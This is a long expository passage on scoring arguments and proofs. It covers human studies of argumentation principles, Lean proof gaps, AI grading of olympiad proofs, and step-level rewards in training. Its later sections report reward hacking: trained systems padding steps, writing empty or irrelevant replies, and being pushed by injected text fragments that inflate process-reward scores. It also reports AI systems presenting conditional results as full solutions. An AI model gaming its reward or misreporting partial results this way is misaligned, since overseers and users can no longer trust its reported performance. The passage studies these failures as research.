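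Researchers who design gradual semantics often justify them with principles that look like common sense, for example that an unrelated argument shouldn't change a ranking. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested whether people follow such principles. The participants were 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, they did 16 tasks, each with two to four short arguments, and rated every argument from "very weak" to "very strong". Of the 98 students, 57 chosen at random also saw a graph of which arguments attacked which, and the other 41 saw only the text.

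| Principle | Followed without graph | Followed with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated arguments don't change the ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Arguments in equivalent positions in a graph get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Graphs of the same shape get the same ranking, whatever the topic | 25% | 64% |
| An argument nobody attacks beats one that somebody attacks | 47% | 73% |
| An argument nobody attacks gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |

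The students with the graph did better on all 44 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. But some departures from the principles probably reflected good judgment. One task included an unopposed argument that the tennis authorities should give young players more money. A student who doubted this argument and gave it less than the top rating broke the last principle. In the bridge report, that principle would give the traffic count the highest strength until somebody challenged it. The graph may have encouraged students to rate the arrows and ignore the content.

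A larger experiment found no significant benefit from the graph. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, asked 1,048 people in Britain and the United States to rate three arguments. In one version, A is the claim that it won't rain today, B is the objection that the clouds mean rain, and C is the reply that clouds of this kind don't produce rain. Since C defeats B, A should end up stronger than B. DF-QuAD also ranks A above B, giving C 0.50, A 0.38 and B 0.25 if all three start at 0.5.

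In each group, only 10% to 17% of people gave ratings that fit this pattern. On average, participants rated A lowest. Petrović and colleagues suggest that A looked weak because it is a bare statement, while B and C include reasons. That reaction is sensible, and the base score is meant to represent it, but the test relied on the assumption that the three arguments differed only in their attacks.

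People did somewhat better at rating the unattacked argument above the attacked ones, with 44% to 70% succeeding, depending on the group. The topic made a significant difference, but the graph did not. In the other version, C says that natural and laboratory-made water are chemically identical, and fewer people rated it highest, apparently because people prefer natural things.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Belgrade students had a tutorial and many tasks, while the later participants had neither and finished in 100 seconds on average. A mistake in the later questionnaire also made the groups uneven, ranging from 116 to 400 people. A reviewer who gets an argument map should probably also get some training in reading it. Neither study measured whether the graph made people's judgments more accurate, which matters more to an evaluator than whether they agreed with the principles.

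### Language models and argument graphs

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether language models rank arguments the way QuAD does, the formula that DF-QuAD improved on. They took 22 argument graphs, most of them from an online debate collection and three from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, and removed the arrows. Four models, including GPT-4o, then ranked the arguments from the text alone. On a scale where 1 means the same order as QuAD's and 0 means no relation, a plain prompt scored 0.11. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play.

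These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. It is also unclear how high the score should be, because QuAD started every argument at 0.5, so what an argument said counted only through its attacks and supports. A model that marked an argument down for being silly would have lost points.

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, give the language model a smaller job. The model looks at two arguments at a time and scores how strongly one attacks the other. A program then calculates the strength of every argument:

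strength = (1 + 0.6 × total defence) / (1 + total attack)

Each attack counts in proportion to the attacker's own strength. An argument defends another by attacking one of its attackers. Because the strengths depend on each other, the program repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

Six language models judged 300 AI-written debates on 50 topics. When the models ranked the arguments directly, their average agreement with each other was 0.34 for sets of independently written arguments and 0.31 for back-and-forth debates. With GRASP, it was 0.62 and 0.63. Direct ranking with an explanation of the criterion didn't have the same effect, and agreement on the back-and-forth debates fell to 0.06. In one debate about police searches, five models ranked the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th when ranking directly. With GRASP, five of the six models ranked it first and the other ranked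 it second.

This is good evidence that models agree more about small questions than about a whole debate, but it isn't evidence that the rankings are right. A program that sorted the arguments alphabetically would produce perfect agreement. Misra and colleagues say that GRASP measures how well an argument survives the attacks in the debate, not whether it is true, so an argument based on a false traffic count would score well if nobody attacked it.

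GRASP can also count the same point twice. If an unopposed argument attacks another at full strength, the target's strength is 1/2. If the arguer adds a paraphrase of the attack, the target's strength falls to 1/3. The method also needs many comparisons for long arguments, such as 1,560 for a debate with 40 arguments.

A graph built by a language model has to be checked before a formula turns it into scores. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) point out in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* that existing systems calculate verdicts without checking the base scores or whether each arrow should be a support or an attack. They planted defects in 112 small graphs that people had drawn, and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review them. The model found at least 96% of each kind of defect, including claims that support each other in a circle. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct originals,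 sometimes because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

An ordinary program caught every planted defect in about a millisecond and raised no false alarms. It checks that each claim has the required fields and a unique identifier, that every link points to something that exists, that the links don't form a circle, and that the claim's words occur in the source text. A claim that repeats another in different words still passes all of these checks.

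## Checking and grading proofs that contain a gap or an error

In mathematics, a program can check the inferences as well as the shape of the graph. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This leaves little room for dispute about the inferences, but someone still has to decide how to treat steps that rely on an unproved claim.

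### Gaps in a Lean proof

In Lean, an author who can't yet prove a statement can write "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean then gives a warning, treats the statement as proved, and still checks everything that uses it. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual, "sorry" works through an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove any statement. The command "#print axioms" lists the axioms behind a theorem, including those it uses only through other theorems. If sorryAx is on the list, the proof or something it relies on has a gap.

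Suppose somebody wrote the bridge report in Lean, proved D, E and G, and put "sorry" for the traffic count A. Lean would accept the inferences to B, F and C, which gives the local judgments. The axiom list for B would include sorryAx, which gives the verdict under full invalidation. The list for C would include sorryAx if the author had proved F from B, but not if the author had proved it from E. Lean doesn't search for other proofs, so an author who had used B would have to notice that E also supports F and rewrite the proof of F, but the proof of C would stay the same.

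The list shows that there is a gap but not where it is. In *Alias for sorry*, Dvořák (2022) asked Lean's user forum how to tell several gaps apart, and another user suggested turning each unproved lemma into a separate axiom. The list then includes every unproved lemma that the theorem uses, much like one of the sets in de Kleer's labels.

Lean can't check whether an axiom is true. The manual gives an example in which a false axiom is enough to prove that 2 = 5. If a file assumes an axiom and also contains a proof that the axiom is false, the contradiction can be used to prove any later claim. Human authors rarely use such a contradiction on purpose, but an automated search for any proof that passes could easily do so.

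The axiom list has sometimes been wrong. Wieser (2025) asked on the forum for a checker that would forbid all but the standard axioms. Another user offered one, but a third pointed out that the function it relied on could return an empty axiom list for a proof that contained a "sorry".

### Blueprint graphs

Large Lean projects often use leanblueprint, a tool that draws the dependency graph of a whole proof. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes its best-known use, a project led by Terence Tao to formalize a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Contributors, including non-experts, could prove individual lemmas without holding the full proof in mind. The project's graph has 218 items and 403 arrows, according to *KnowTeX* (2026).

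A contributor can prove a lemma before anyone has proved the results it depends on, and the colours on the graph show when this has happened. A theorem turns green when its own proof is finished, and dark green when the proofs of all its ancestors are finished too. A theorem that is green but not dark green has passed the check on its own proof, but at least one of its ancestors is still unproved. Other colours help people plan the work; in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), blue marks items that are ready to state or prove, and orange marks items that still lack earlier material.

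*LeanArchitect* (2026) presents a tool that works out these labels from the Lean code. In one example, the proof that a + b = b + a uses an earlier lemma. The tool marks this proof as complete, pending the lemma, if the only "sorry" is in the lemma, but not if the proof itself contains "sorry".

The colours are reliable only if the links between the graph and the code are correct. Park notes that authors declare the arrows in a blueprint themselves. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a major theorem in quantum computing theory, warns that a green item may link to a weakened version of the theorem, or to a helper result that assumes something unproved. `#print axioms` wouldn't reveal either problem, because an assumption written into a theorem's statement isn't an axiom. The project therefore runs a script that searches the green items for signs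 of such assumptions and stops the build if it finds any. A mathematician then decides whether the assumption belongs in the theorem.

### Completing a proof from its skeleton

In November 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues presented MathEye, a program that uses their method of checking past a failed step. It starts with a language model's draft of a Lean proof, which usually contains errors. MathEye replaces the smallest failing block with "sorry" and checks the proof again. If the error remains, it replaces the next larger block, and so on. Every step in the resulting skeleton holds if the gaps are granted.

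MathEye then uses the dependency graph to choose questions for a mathematician. In one proof about odd functions, the model had failed to prove either that f(0) = 0 or an integral formula. MathEye estimated that confirming these would take 1 and 2 units of effort. Confirming a lemma that followed from both would take only 2 units, so MathEye chose one question about the lemma instead of two separate questions.

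The researchers tested MathEye on 30 theorems from sources such as graduate qualifying exams, with mathematics students answering its questions. It completed 28 proofs, with a median of five questions and about three minutes of a student's time. Five AI systems working without human help completed nine between them, even when they could revise their proofs using Lean's error messages. Asking about every gap would have taken 416 questions, and choosing them with the graph reduced this to 187.

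These 28 proofs are not complete in the usual sense, because when a student answers yes, MathEye adds the statement as a "certified assumption" that Lean hasn't checked. The evaluation recorded how long the students took but not how often they were right, and a wrong yes could make everything that depends on it worthless. Also, the other systems were older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the best AI systems now produce far longer Lean proofs.

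### Theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have long valued correct work on an unproved premise. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. For more than a century, it has been the premise of many conditional theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is X". Helge von Koch showed in 1901 that the hypothesis, if true, would give a very accurate estimate of how many primes are below any number. In Lowell Schoenfeld's 1976 version, the estimate for a trillion is off by at most about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes.

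Readers could accept these inferences without accepting X. Lean can express the same distinction. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Lean's main library. An author can make that statement a condition of a theorem. The theorem then states only that X follows from the hypothesis, so its proof has no gap and needs no "sorry".

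*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Every theorem that had assumed only the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional, and nobody had to recheck von Koch's reasoning. In Lean, an author can now supply the new theorem wherever an old one takes the hypothesis as an assumption.

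The proof also covers a generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, as Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Artin's conjecture on primitive roots is still conditional because it assumes the hypothesis for a wider class of functions.

If the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be false, the theorems that assume it would still be correct, but they would give no reason to believe their conclusions. Some could be repaired. The hypothesis states that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part ½. If some were further to the right, but none beyond a value θ less than 1, von Koch's method would still limit the error in estimating the number of primes up to x, but to roughly x^θ instead of roughly √x. Similarly, looking up the correct traffic count in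 the design table uses the same method but gives a different result.

An argument from a false premise can even be part of a complete proof. Gauss conjectured that only finitely many number systems of a certain kind share any given "class number", which measures how far factorization into primes fails to be unique. Erich Hecke proved this assuming that the generalized hypothesis is true, in a result published in 1918. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved it assuming that the hypothesis is false. One of the two assumptions had to hold, so Gauss was right either way. The 2026 proof shows that Heilbronn's assumption was false, but his argument was still half of a valid proof.

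AI systems that work on open problems also produce conditional theorems, which may be presented as full solutions. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that records how each result relates to the original question. On nine parts of open problems in machine learning theory, two runs produced results that matched the original scope, and the other seven produced special cases, results about restricted methods or conditional theorems. The paper also describes Danus, a system in which AI agents share a store of checked facts. If a fact is later rejected, Danus can remove everything that rests on it. This protects the other agents, but unless the system keeps a copy, it also loses valid work that could be restored by repairing the rejected fact.

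### Marks for work after a mistake

Most proofs are written in ordinary language, and a person or an AI model has to grade them. A marking scheme lists what a solution should contain and how many points each part is worth. Mathematics schemes in Britain commonly use M marks for a suitable method, A marks for an accurate result, and B marks that don't depend on an M mark. A student who misses an M mark can't get the A marks that depend on it, so dependent marks work like full invalidation. Follow-through marks, which credit correct work based on an earlier wrong result, work like independent scoring. Exam boards can use both in the same question.

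Follow-through marks take more work to award. If the bridge report were an exam answer, the examiner would have to look up 12,000 vehicles in the design table to see whether 2029 followed from the wrong count, then look up 2,100 if another student had written that instead. This is manageable with numbers because there is only one correct way to continue from each wrong value, but there may be none for a proof that starts from a wrong definition.

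### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested AI graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each scored from 0 to 7. The researchers started with correct solutions, picked target grades at random, and planted errors to match. They penalized errors in fundamental steps more heavily, because a solution with a gap there usually loses points on later parts of the marking scheme too. The grades are therefore closer to full invalidation than to follow-through marking.

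Two experts graded every solution separately. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 for the two experts. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large differences most. The paper also cites agreement of about 90% when judges only mark competition proofs right or wrong, but eight possible grades leave more room for disagreement than two. None of these figures measures how reliably people award marks for the work that follows an error, which is probably one of the harder parts of grading.

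The researchers gave 20 models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and also tested 14 of them without either. The table shows how well some of those 14 agreed with the experts in a single attempt.

| Model | Kappa with scheme | Kappa without scheme | Average error with scheme, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
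| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | +2.9 |

Ten of the 14 models agreed better with the experts when they had the scheme, and the other four are the last four in the table. Nearly all the models graded too generously when they had it. No model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70, which Ospanov and colleagues treat as the minimum for acceptable automated grading, even when the model's most common grade from 16 attempts was used. Newer models may do better. Because the scheme always came with a correct solution, the experiment can't show which of the two helped or misled a model.

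### The cupcake proof

One of the olympiad problems is about sharing a circle of cupcakes among n people. Each person gives every cupcake a score, and can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each totalling at least 1 by that person's scores. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets a total of at least 1. The reference proof links people to groups of cupcakes and then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching every person to a different group.

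In one of the solutions with planted errors, the opening definition wrongly links a person to a cupcake if that cupcake alone is worth at least 1 to them. The experts gave the solution 0. Without the scheme, GPT-5 mini gave it an average of 0.75 over 16 attempts. In a typical response, it called the definition a fatal flaw and said the later arguments relied on it. With the scheme, the average was 5.62. GPT-5 mini typically gave no points for the definition but gave partial credit for Hall's theorem and a later step, while noting that both depended on the wrong definition.

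Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the scheme dividing the grading into separate decisions. They argue that small models match the solution's wording to each item and miss how the steps depend on each other, whereas stronger models carry the error through. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro did much the same. On a cupcake solution that the experts had graded 0, it typically took off points for the wrong definition but gave full marks for the two later parts, for an average grade of 5.25.

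Follow-through marks give credit for steps after an error, but only if the later step is correct once the earlier mistake is granted. The step using Hall's theorem isn't. Suppose two people share four cupcakes arranged in a circle, and each person scores every cupcake at 0.5. Each person can divide the circle into two pairs worth 1, so the conditions of the problem are met. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, so the wrong definition doesn't link anyone to a cupcake, and Hall's theorem can't match anybody. The step therefore has its own error and should fail even under independent scoring.

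A teacher might still want to give a point for thinking of Hall's theorem, because finding the right tool is a large part of solving the problem. That is reasonable, but the point then rewards the student's insight and doesn't mean that the proof is correct. The marking scheme should state whether its points measure insight or correctness. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the scheme they know for the 2026 olympiad does specify deductions that apply to the whole solution. Without such an instruction, an expert and a model can identify the same flaw and still give scores five points apart because they are using different rules.

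In other cases, the model gave a high grade because it missed the flaw. When given the scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts to a solution to the cupcake problem that the experts had graded 0. It described the faulty graph as "a viable reformulation", although without the scheme it had called the construction a fundamental misunderstanding.

Repeating the grading and taking the most common grade doesn't help much when a model makes the same mistake every time. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues therefore had the model write the best case it could for each grade from 0 to 7, then rate the strength of each case. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average overmarking from 1.4 points to 0.3 and raised its kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. In the cupcake example, the case for 0 was that a valid theorem applied to a broken graph earns no marks. Part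 of the improvement may come from stricter grading, because the method chooses the lower grade in a tie.

### Verifiers that reject any flawed proof

The main question about a research proof is usually whether it establishes the theorem, so partial marks are of little use. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 tell AI verifiers to reject a proof if they find any serious flaw. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the first-error cut-off. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) collects several independent reviews and rejects the proof if there is one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approve. This makes sense, because general approval from other reviewers doesn't refute a counterexample.

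The projects differ on which flaws count. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) is one of the strictest. It tells its verifier to reject a proof for any gap, or even a "minor" concern, in a load-bearing step, and to treat an uncertain step as unproved even if it looks routine. But the rejection rule covers only load-bearing steps. In the bridge report, the false traffic count isn't load-bearing for C, because the inspection also supports F. A verifier that applied the rule carefully would accept C, while one that stopped at the first error would reject the report at its first line.

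*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) is more lenient about small omissions. Its reviewer may fill in minor routine details if the review discloses this, but may not silently repair a substantive gap. *AdvancedMathBench* makes a similar distinction between recoverable and fatal errors, although it still doesn't count a proof with a recoverable error as fully correct.

A strict verifier also needs a way to handle false alarms, since even a low rate per step can cause it to reject most long proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate components, checks each one, and sends any objections to a second model. That model can dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage from the original proof that correctly supplies the missing reasoning, not by arguing that the objection is mathematically wrong. This rule catches problems introduced by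 the rewriting and keeps the second model from dismissing too many objections, but it also means that a mistaken objection from the first check usually stands.

Some apparent false alarms point to real errors in the proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested a method that rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. The researchers then reviewed proofs that the method had rejected but the dataset labelled correct. With GPT-5 mini or a stronger model, the verifier had usually found a critical error that the original graders had missed. Other rejections were over typos and easily fixed slips, or happened because the verifier misunderstood the problem. The measured false-alarm rate was therefore too high, at least on this dataset of olympiad proofs, and strict verifiers may be more accurate than their scores suggest.

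Written proofs also lack an automatic list of axioms, so a reviewer has to track which results are conditional. In *TCSAlgBench*, a direct proof may cite a smaller result from its own breakdown of the problem only if that result has been proved. *Stellar Colosseum* reviews the parts of a proof first, then checks that the assembled proof doesn't treat a conditional claim as established. If one section misuses a result from another, the review names both sections so the system can repair the proof. If the error undermines the central strategy, the system goes back to looking for a different approach.

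## Using step scores as a training reward

When a developer uses step scores as a training reward, a flaw in the scoring rule changes the arguments an AI system writes as well as the grades they receive. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the system writes several responses to the same problem. Training then makes the parts that scored above a baseline, often the average for the other responses, more likely in future and the parts that scored below it less likely. The system can therefore learn to exploit the flaw, which machine learning researchers call reward hacking.

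The usual tests of process reward models reveal little about how well step scores work as a training reward. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests measure how well a model locates errors or ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones. They don't measure what happens when a system writes its solutions to maximize the model's score.

### What each rule rewards

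The table lists tactics that can raise a score without improving the argument. Tactics marked "inferred" follow from how a rule works, but none of the training experiments shows a system learning them.

| Tactic | What rewards it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Padding with easy, valid steps | Adding or averaging step scores | Observed in household tasks |
| Merging steps into one | A baseline that charges for each step | Observed in mathematics |
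| Hiding a dependency | Full invalidation, and partial credit to a lesser degree | Inferred |
| Abandoning work after an error | The first-error cut-off, and full invalidation for steps that depend on the error | Inferred |
| Preparing without ever finishing | Paying for progress but not for the result | Observed in shopping and search tasks |
| Writing almost nothing | Taking the lowest step score | Observed in mathematics |
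| Making a second mistake near the first | Partial credit measured from the nearest failure | Derived from the formula |

Padding can raise the score under several rules, not only independent scoring. Suppose the engineer adds ten true but useless statements to the bridge report, such as the bridge's length in metres and then in feet. The average rises from 0.86 to 0.94 under independent scoring, from 0.71 to 0.88 under full invalidation with alternatives, and from 0.51 to 0.80 under partial credit with λ = 1. None of the additions depends on the false traffic count, so all three rules give them full credit. The first-error cut-off would give 0.59 instead of 0 if the engineer put all ten at the start. Independent scoring differs only in that it also gives full credit to padding that depends on the false count.

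A reward based only on the final value of C would remove this incentive, but it would give the system a single number for the whole argument instead of the detail that step scores are meant to provide.

Hiding a dependency raises the score most under literal full invalidation. If the engineer deletes the traffic count and the evaluator can't tell that B is false, the score rises from 3 of 7 to 6 of 6. Under independent scoring, the same deletion raises it only from 6 of 7 to 6 of 6. The best defence is probably to give no credit for any unsupported claim that the evaluator can't confirm.

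A rule can also penalize continuing after a mistake. A simplified version of the reward in *Save the Good Prefix* equals the share of steps before the first error. Under it, a ten-step solution with an error at step six would earn 50%, while one that stopped right after the error would earn 83%. The system would earn more by stopping than by working on other parts of the problem.

### Padding in household tasks

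In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed padding in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. They trained a small language model on these tasks, rewarding it for success and for individual steps. In one version, a simple rule gave each step a score of 1 unless it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result. This is close to independent scoring, because the score doesn't depend on whether the step helped.

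The agent soon stopped taking actions that had no effect. But it spent more of its steps looking around, checking what it was carrying and examining objects, all of which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds of training, it completed 11.7% of the validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for an agent rewarded only for success.

In another version, a separate AI model read the whole attempt and estimated the probability that each step had made progress. Success rose to 71.1%, and those idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%. Fan and colleagues ran each version only once in this comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss. An evaluator of arguments could similarly ask whether each step helps to establish the conclusion. That question would catch the step giving the bridge's length in feet, which easily passes a local judgment.

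The same progress scores caused trouble in WebShop, a simulated online shop, because the baseline was the average score across all steps. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored below that average and its searches scored above it. Training against this baseline taught the agent to browse more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

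### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all the rewards from that step to the end of the response. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong with a process reward model. In one of its training examples, a response with a wrong final answer had three preliminary thinking steps and six solution steps. The sums were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the thinking steps, and between −0.17 and −1.24 for the solution steps. Training on this response makes thinking more likely and solving less likely, so the system learns to think about problems without solving them.

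Their alternative, PURE, uses the lowest step score in the response:

- Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit.
- Every step after the worst one gets 0.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives low scores the most weight. In the same example, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first incorrect step received the lowest, −0.32. Adding good steps can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. The minimum is also stricter than the first-error cut-off, since correct steps before the error lose their credit too.

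To compare the two methods, Cheng and colleagues trained language models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a process reward model that had learned from human step labels. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the main model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. Training on the true answers instead gave 48.3 and needed about three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

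Gaming appeared at training step 270, when the process reward model's scores kept rising while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The system had started to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. A process reward model of this type scores each step from the text so far, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. The problem occurred in every experiment that relied on these scores alone. Taking the minimum step score can't correct it, because a reply with no mathematics has no mathematical error to lower the score.

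Supplying the true answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Most of the gain came from one of the five benchmarks, so the stability is the more convincing result. Training on the summed scores collapsed at step 25 with or without the true answers.

In another run, the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores, and training collapsed at step 365. The system had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that an automatic checker still marked correct, and the collapse came only five training steps after the first of these. Withholding the reward from repetitive solutions made little difference, because the system produced kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

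### Why the system wrote one giant step

In some of the PURE experiments, the system learned to put its whole solution into a single very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues traced this behaviour to the baseline rather than the minimum, which had seemed a plausible cause because a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

They had been subtracting the other responses' average reward per step from every step. Suppose all the responses to a problem have a lowest score of 0.6, and the other responses have six steps each. PURE's adjusted rewards add up to roughly the minimum, so the average per step is about 0.1. The credit at the start of a response is then:

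- **Six steps:** 0.6 − 6 × 0.1 = 0
- **One step:** 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5

The minimum is the same for both responses, and the longer one gets less credit only because the calculation subtracts the baseline six times. The researchers switched to a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps. A fallible judge could still give the system a mild reason to merge steps, because each extra step is another chance of a false alarm, but this separate effect has only been inferred so far.

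An early study, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023), found no advantage for the minimum. The researchers gave a small model a single reward for each solution, based on the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores. The average and minimum did badly, and the maximum worked best on grade-school problems. PURE is much better evidence about the minimum, because the model in the earlier study was very weak by current standards and the researchers used different training settings for different methods.

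### How easily a system can game the scorer

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked three public process reward models by searching for short strings of text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions to hard competition problems. A solution's score was its last step's score for the two Skywork models and its lowest step score for the Qwen model.

| Model | Average score before | With 100 added text fragments |
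|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The fragments that inflated the smaller Skywork model's scores were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. They also worked on problems the researchers hadn't used in the search, raising the score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 at best. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to the minimum, since raising one step's score pushed others down. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training, and the researchers put the added text before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork.

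The minimum gave less protection once a system trained against it. The researchers trained a small language model using only the process reward models' scores. Its rewards rose above 0.9 while it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. A model that small would struggle with these problems anyway, so the low accuracy is less informative than the high rewards that accompanied it. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style. Training against Skywork's model produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against Qwen's produced very short text that avoided errors by containing almost nothing, much like the empty replies in the PURE experiments.

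Some weaknesses are visible before training starts. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, but Qwen's mostly left it unchanged. A judge with that weakness would give full marks to a sound argument for replacing the bridge, even if the question was about bus fares.

Better scorers seem to reduce gaming without ending it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two scorers trained on the same solutions, one with step labels and one without. Systems trained against the scorer that used labels soon learned to game it. Gaming was rarer and milder with the other scorer, but it still occurred.

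### Comparing the three rules in training

Experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing independent scoring, partial credit and full invalidation as training rewards. Their method, DARS, represents a task as a graph of requirements. In ALFWorld, each object has a chain: find it, pick it up, heat, cool or clean it if necessary, and put it in the right place. In WebShop, product type and price are separate starting points, and details such as size and colour depend on the product type.

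An AI annotator reads each attempt and notes when a step verifies a requirement, breaks it or repairs it. An ordinary program does the rest. It uses the partial-credit formula to give every requirement a value V, and calculates the progress made so far:

progress = (sum of all V) / (number of requirements)

The reward for a step is the change in progress it causes. Most of the experiments cap the reward at 0.3 in either direction.

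Suppose an AI system writes the bridge report in page order and λ = 1. The false traffic count gets no reward. D, E and G each get 1/7, or about 0.14, while B gets 0.05, F gets 0.02 and C gets 0.01. The system therefore still has good reason to work on the inspection and the costs, but very little to build further on the traffic count.

The next table gives the share of ALFWorld tasks that agents completed after training with different values of λ.

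| λ | Equivalent rule | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent scoring | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | Partial credit | 94.3% |
| 1 | Partial credit | 91.4% |
| Infinite | Full invalidation | 84.2% |

Each row shows the checkpoint that did best in validation from a single training run, so the order of the two partial-credit rows could easily be due to chance. The advantage of partial credit over independent scoring has more support. In a separate pair of runs, λ = 1 reached 92.0% and λ = 0 reached 86.0%, and with a larger model the figures were 98.6% and 95.2%. The difference was small in mathematics, where a small model averaged 58.2% with λ = 1 and 57.5% with λ = 0 on three sets of competition problems. The model had also averaged 57.5% before training.

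The discount matters only when a system makes an error and then does more work that depends on it. That happened in 2% to 12% of the recorded attempts, so the size of λ's effect is a little surprising.

Full invalidation did worst, but the reason isn't clear. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that dependent steps may contain something worth learning, or that a mild discount does less damage when the annotator is wrong. Their checks make the second explanation quite plausible. When the original annotator read 1,000 failed attempts twice, only about two-thirds of the breaks it marked in one reading appeared in the other. The sweep over λ used a smaller model trained to imitate this annotator. Under full invalidation, each wrongly marked break would have removed the credit for every later step that depended on it.

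These are also agent tasks, not arguments, and every requirement in them is necessary. They include no alternative like the bridge inspection, so the experiment doesn't test full invalidation when alternatives exist.

### What happens without the right graph

The researchers also replaced WebShop's requirement graph with a chain that followed the order of events in each attempt. An error then reduced the credit for every later step, related or not, like a milder version of a first-error cut-off. Success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%, and the average score for partly correct purchases fell from 79.5 to 61.1. Among the recorded attempts affected by the change, a quarter lost more than half their credit. The same change would hardly have mattered on ALFWorld, because its graphs are already chains.

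This is good evidence that treating unrelated steps as dependent does harm, but weaker evidence that the correct graph helps, because an agent trained in the same shop without step rewards succeeded 65.9% of the time. DARS did better, at 67.7%, only after the researchers raised the cap on rewards from 0.3 to 1.

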